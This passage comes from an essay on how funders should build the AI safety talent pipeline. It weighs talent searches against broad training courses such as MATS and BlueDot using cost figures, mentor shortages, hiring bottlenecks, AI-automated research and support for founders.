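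Real prices differ even more than the invented ones. MATS once put its cost at about $35,000 per scholar, excluding staff time, and Kidd, its co-leader, later offered extra places for summer 2025 at the same price. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a stipend and computing power that can together exceed $60,000 over 12 weeks, not counting housing, meals and travel. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that its course cost roughly £440 per student and that 342 of 450 applicants received offers. But MATS has expected its scholars to know the material that BlueDot's course teaches, so the two programs are more like successive stages of training than competitors.

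### Choosing people who would have succeeded anyway

A programme can pick excellent people and still change little. Suppose 90% of the ten people in the search would have entered the field anyway, and the search raises this to 95%. The search then adds about 5 units. If the training raises its students' chances of entering the field from 20% to 30%, it adds 56 units, even though 70% of its students go elsewhere. A donor who compared only the two lists of alumni would fund the search, although the training adds more.

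According to *2022 AI alignment course*, a summary of BlueDot's results, 105 more participants were working on AI safety after the course than before it, but only about 20 of them probably owed this to the course. The other 85 were already interested, and the course sped up their move into the field. If all 342 people offered a place accepted, each additional career cost about £7,500. That is cheap, though BlueDot itself decided which careers to count.

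Most MATS scholars in 2023 were studying for a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject, and MATS said it believed most would have worked in AI or machine learning without the program. It offered this as reassurance that it was not expanding the AI industry. If that is right, MATS mainly affects what its scholars work on. This matters a lot if they would otherwise have made models more capable, and much less if they already planned to work on safety.

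### A small field or a large one

Ngo now wants outreach to aim at the very best people, but in a 2018 discussion with Pace he favoured a broad, diverse community, while Pace favoured a narrow, committed one. Ngo argued that many useful people work better inside a system than outside it. For example, a brilliant but absent-minded mathematician may do well in a doctoral programme but never manage to teach herself the field. Ngo has since changed his mind about how much people differ, but that does not answer his earlier point, because an exceptional person can still need an established path to follow.

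In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field should grow 10 to 100 times over in eight years, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. He estimates that the number of working researchers is growing 25% a year, which would make the field only six times larger over the same period. AI companies have been growing two- or threefold every year. He argues that if quality falls, later programmes and grantmakers can apply stricter standards.

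A critic in the comments replied that stricter standards do not solve the problem, because people who feel entitled to a place will work to look like good candidates. This lowers ρ in the funder's calculation. If growth reduced ρ from 0.5 to 0.3, the ten people picked by the search would produce about 4% of all output instead of 9%, so broad recruitment would also make the search less effective. Recruiters interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) have met applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs, although they blame AI-written applications rather than the size of the field.

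Kidd answered that MATS's acceptance rate had dropped from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings had risen. The critic was right that a falling acceptance rate proves little, since many polished but weak applicants would also lower it. The ratings are better evidence, but the mentors have changed, and newer ones may care more about machine-learning skill. The critic thought half of recent participants could barely explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed this and said the programme had shifted from theory towards experiments. Ratings by the same mentors over several years would help settle the dispute.

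Other critics worry more about where trainees end up than about their quality. MATS argued in 2023 that one additional typical safety researcher outweighs 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more powerful. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS has since raised that figure to perhaps 100 and reported that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. Another commenter objected that some safety research mainly makes current models more useful, and so also speeds up AI development.

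Even if that is true of some of the eight, at the old ratio of 1 to 5 the programme would do net harm only if more than about four-fifths of them sped up AI as much as a capabilities researcher does. If the two kinds of researcher matter equally, the threshold is 44%. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether safety jobs at AI companies make anyone safer, and only a small part of it is about people moving into openly labelled capabilities jobs.

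A talent search can rely less on averages than broad training can. Ten people chosen for their capacity to change things can do unusual harm, and a test of ability does not show which of them will. A search therefore has to judge character and aims as well as talent, with only a few cases to learn from.

### What the field is short of

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of published material up to April 2026, does not support simply training more juniors, because supervisors are scarce. Many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for. For senior operations posts, employers mostly find juniors who share the mission or experienced people who do not. The review still favours new programmes if they train senior people or fill neglected roles.

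Its author had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on posts by MATS and Coefficient Giving, both of which are committed to this kind of work. But other sources support the same conclusion. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for everything else. It also describes a policy institute whose fellowship drew thousands of applications, while only a few qualified people applied to run it.

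A shortage of supervisors makes any funder selective. Suppose 20 mentors can each take three of the 1,000 applicants. The funder can place only 60, however much money it has. One more mentor would open three places, each for someone with an expected output of about 2.9 times the average. Persuading a good researcher to supervise may therefore be worth more than finding another good junior researcher. According to the review, a research manager need not be a great researcher, so the pool of candidates is larger than it looks.

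A fixed number of jobs limits the gain from training in the same way. In the first example, a 5-point effect on 200 trainees added 28 units. If three-quarters of the extra entrants took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled, the gain would be 7 units. A search with a 30-point effect on people who start new work would then be four times as good.

Part of the shortage may come from how organisations choose candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports 670 applications for one post, and one hiring manager who regularly saw at least 20 apparently qualified people in a round. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and one experienced candidate went through eight stages in eight months. One organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Most of the 25 interviewees were trying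 to enter the field, so they had reason to blame the hiring process. Still, if good candidates are already applying, better selection would help sooner than attracting more applicants.

### When AI does the research

In interviews in late 2025, MATS heard that AI agents were building entire software features at some AI companies. Senior engineers got more from the agents than juniors did, because they noticed bad designs that juniors accepted and someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who could choose good problems and direct AI systems. Anthropic's statement to investors about automated research shows how quickly the change has come.

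AI could strengthen or weaken the case for searching for the few people with the best judgement, depending on how it changes the differences in researchers' output. Suppose a researcher's output is judgement multiplied by execution, and that each contributes half of the variance behind σ = 2. If AI carries out everyone's experiments equally well, only judgement still varies, so σ falls to 1.4 and the top 1% by prediction produce about 5% of output instead of 9%. If good judgement also lets people direct more AI agents, so that doubling judgement nearly triples output, σ rises to 2.1 and the top 1%'s share to 10%.

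AI may also take over the judgement. MATS's interviewees assumed that people would keep this advantage for some time, but that assumption looks less safe a year later. If people lose it, neither talent searches nor broad training will add much research. One commenter on Bergal's post, who favoured spending less now on the earliest stages of recruitment, guessed that about half of the people starting in the next year would always lag behind the best AI systems at AI research. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation and coordinate, and the first commenter agreed that the argument is much weaker for policy and communications. On this view, the 300 non-research fellows matter more than one would expect from their number.

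Bringing people into the field sooner is also worth relatively more when the horizon is short. If BlueDot's course brought in the 85 already interested people six months sooner, it would add about 43 years of work. The 20 new careers are worth 600 years of work if people's contributions matter for another 30 years, but only 60 if they matter for three. On the shorter horizon, programmes that mostly speed up people's entry look nearly as good as those that persuade new people to join, and programmes for schoolchildren look worst, because their students may arrive too late.

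### Wide entry and later selection

A funder can also use cheap training to improve its search. Suppose it offers all 1,000 applicants a $500 course, and using their coursework to choose among them raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.7. The ten people it picks should then produce about 18% of all output instead of 9%. With a 30-point effect, the search adds 53 units instead of 28, and the total cost rises from $1 million to $1.5 million. The return per dollar is higher even if the course converts nobody. The figure of 0.7 is a guess, but people's work is usually a better guide than their applications.

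The entry stage has to be good, because a poor introduction can lose the people the search is meant to find. 80,000 Hours notes that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, since they have high standards and good alternatives.

It is harder to decide how long to watch people before choosing. Some of MATS's interviewees thought three months was too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many people. Suppose an employer with five jobs can watch either 50 people for three months or 225 for four weeks. If ρ is 0.7 for the longer trial and 0.5 for the shorter one, the five people hired should produce 7.0 times the average after the short trials and 5.5 times after the long ones. If the short trial's ρ is only 0.4, its figure drops to 5.1 and the longer trial is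 better. These estimates assume that the extra candidates are as good as the first 50, which favors the short trial.

To waste less talent, programmes could also send applicants they narrowly reject straight to the interview stage of similar programmes, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests. This requires almost no extra resources and gives a second chance to candidates whom one set of judges underrated.

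The history of MATS is a reason not to be too confident in narrow strategies. Stanford students started it as a part-time project. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood had different philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and that MATS looks "at the very least competitive". He said a rule against working on MATS early on would have been badly wrong. He is judging in hindsight, but his praise is somewhat more credible because MATS is the alternative to his own approach.

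### Backing founders

Founders can ease the job shortage that limits a pipeline, and MATS added a track for them in autumn 2026. But according to the talent review, incubators and funders want founders to have credibility, which people usually earn through selective research programmes. Those programmes filter out many people who might be better at running an organisation than at research.

Kidd's critic also wants more organisations, but only from people who have shown in public writing that they understand the problem. Otherwise, the critic expects young founders to sell training environments for AI models to the big laboratories. Kidd knew of only two companies doing this, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more such companies would follow.

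A funder does not need to settle this in advance. It can give many founders enough money for a few months and reserve larger sums for those whose early work is good and aimed at the right problem. One commenter on Bergal's post proposed insurance for people who try to build up the field and fail, paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they cannot find another decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 a person, but the commenter expected most claims to last only a few months. The insurance would attract capable people who cannot afford the risk and whom a search for bold founders tends to miss.
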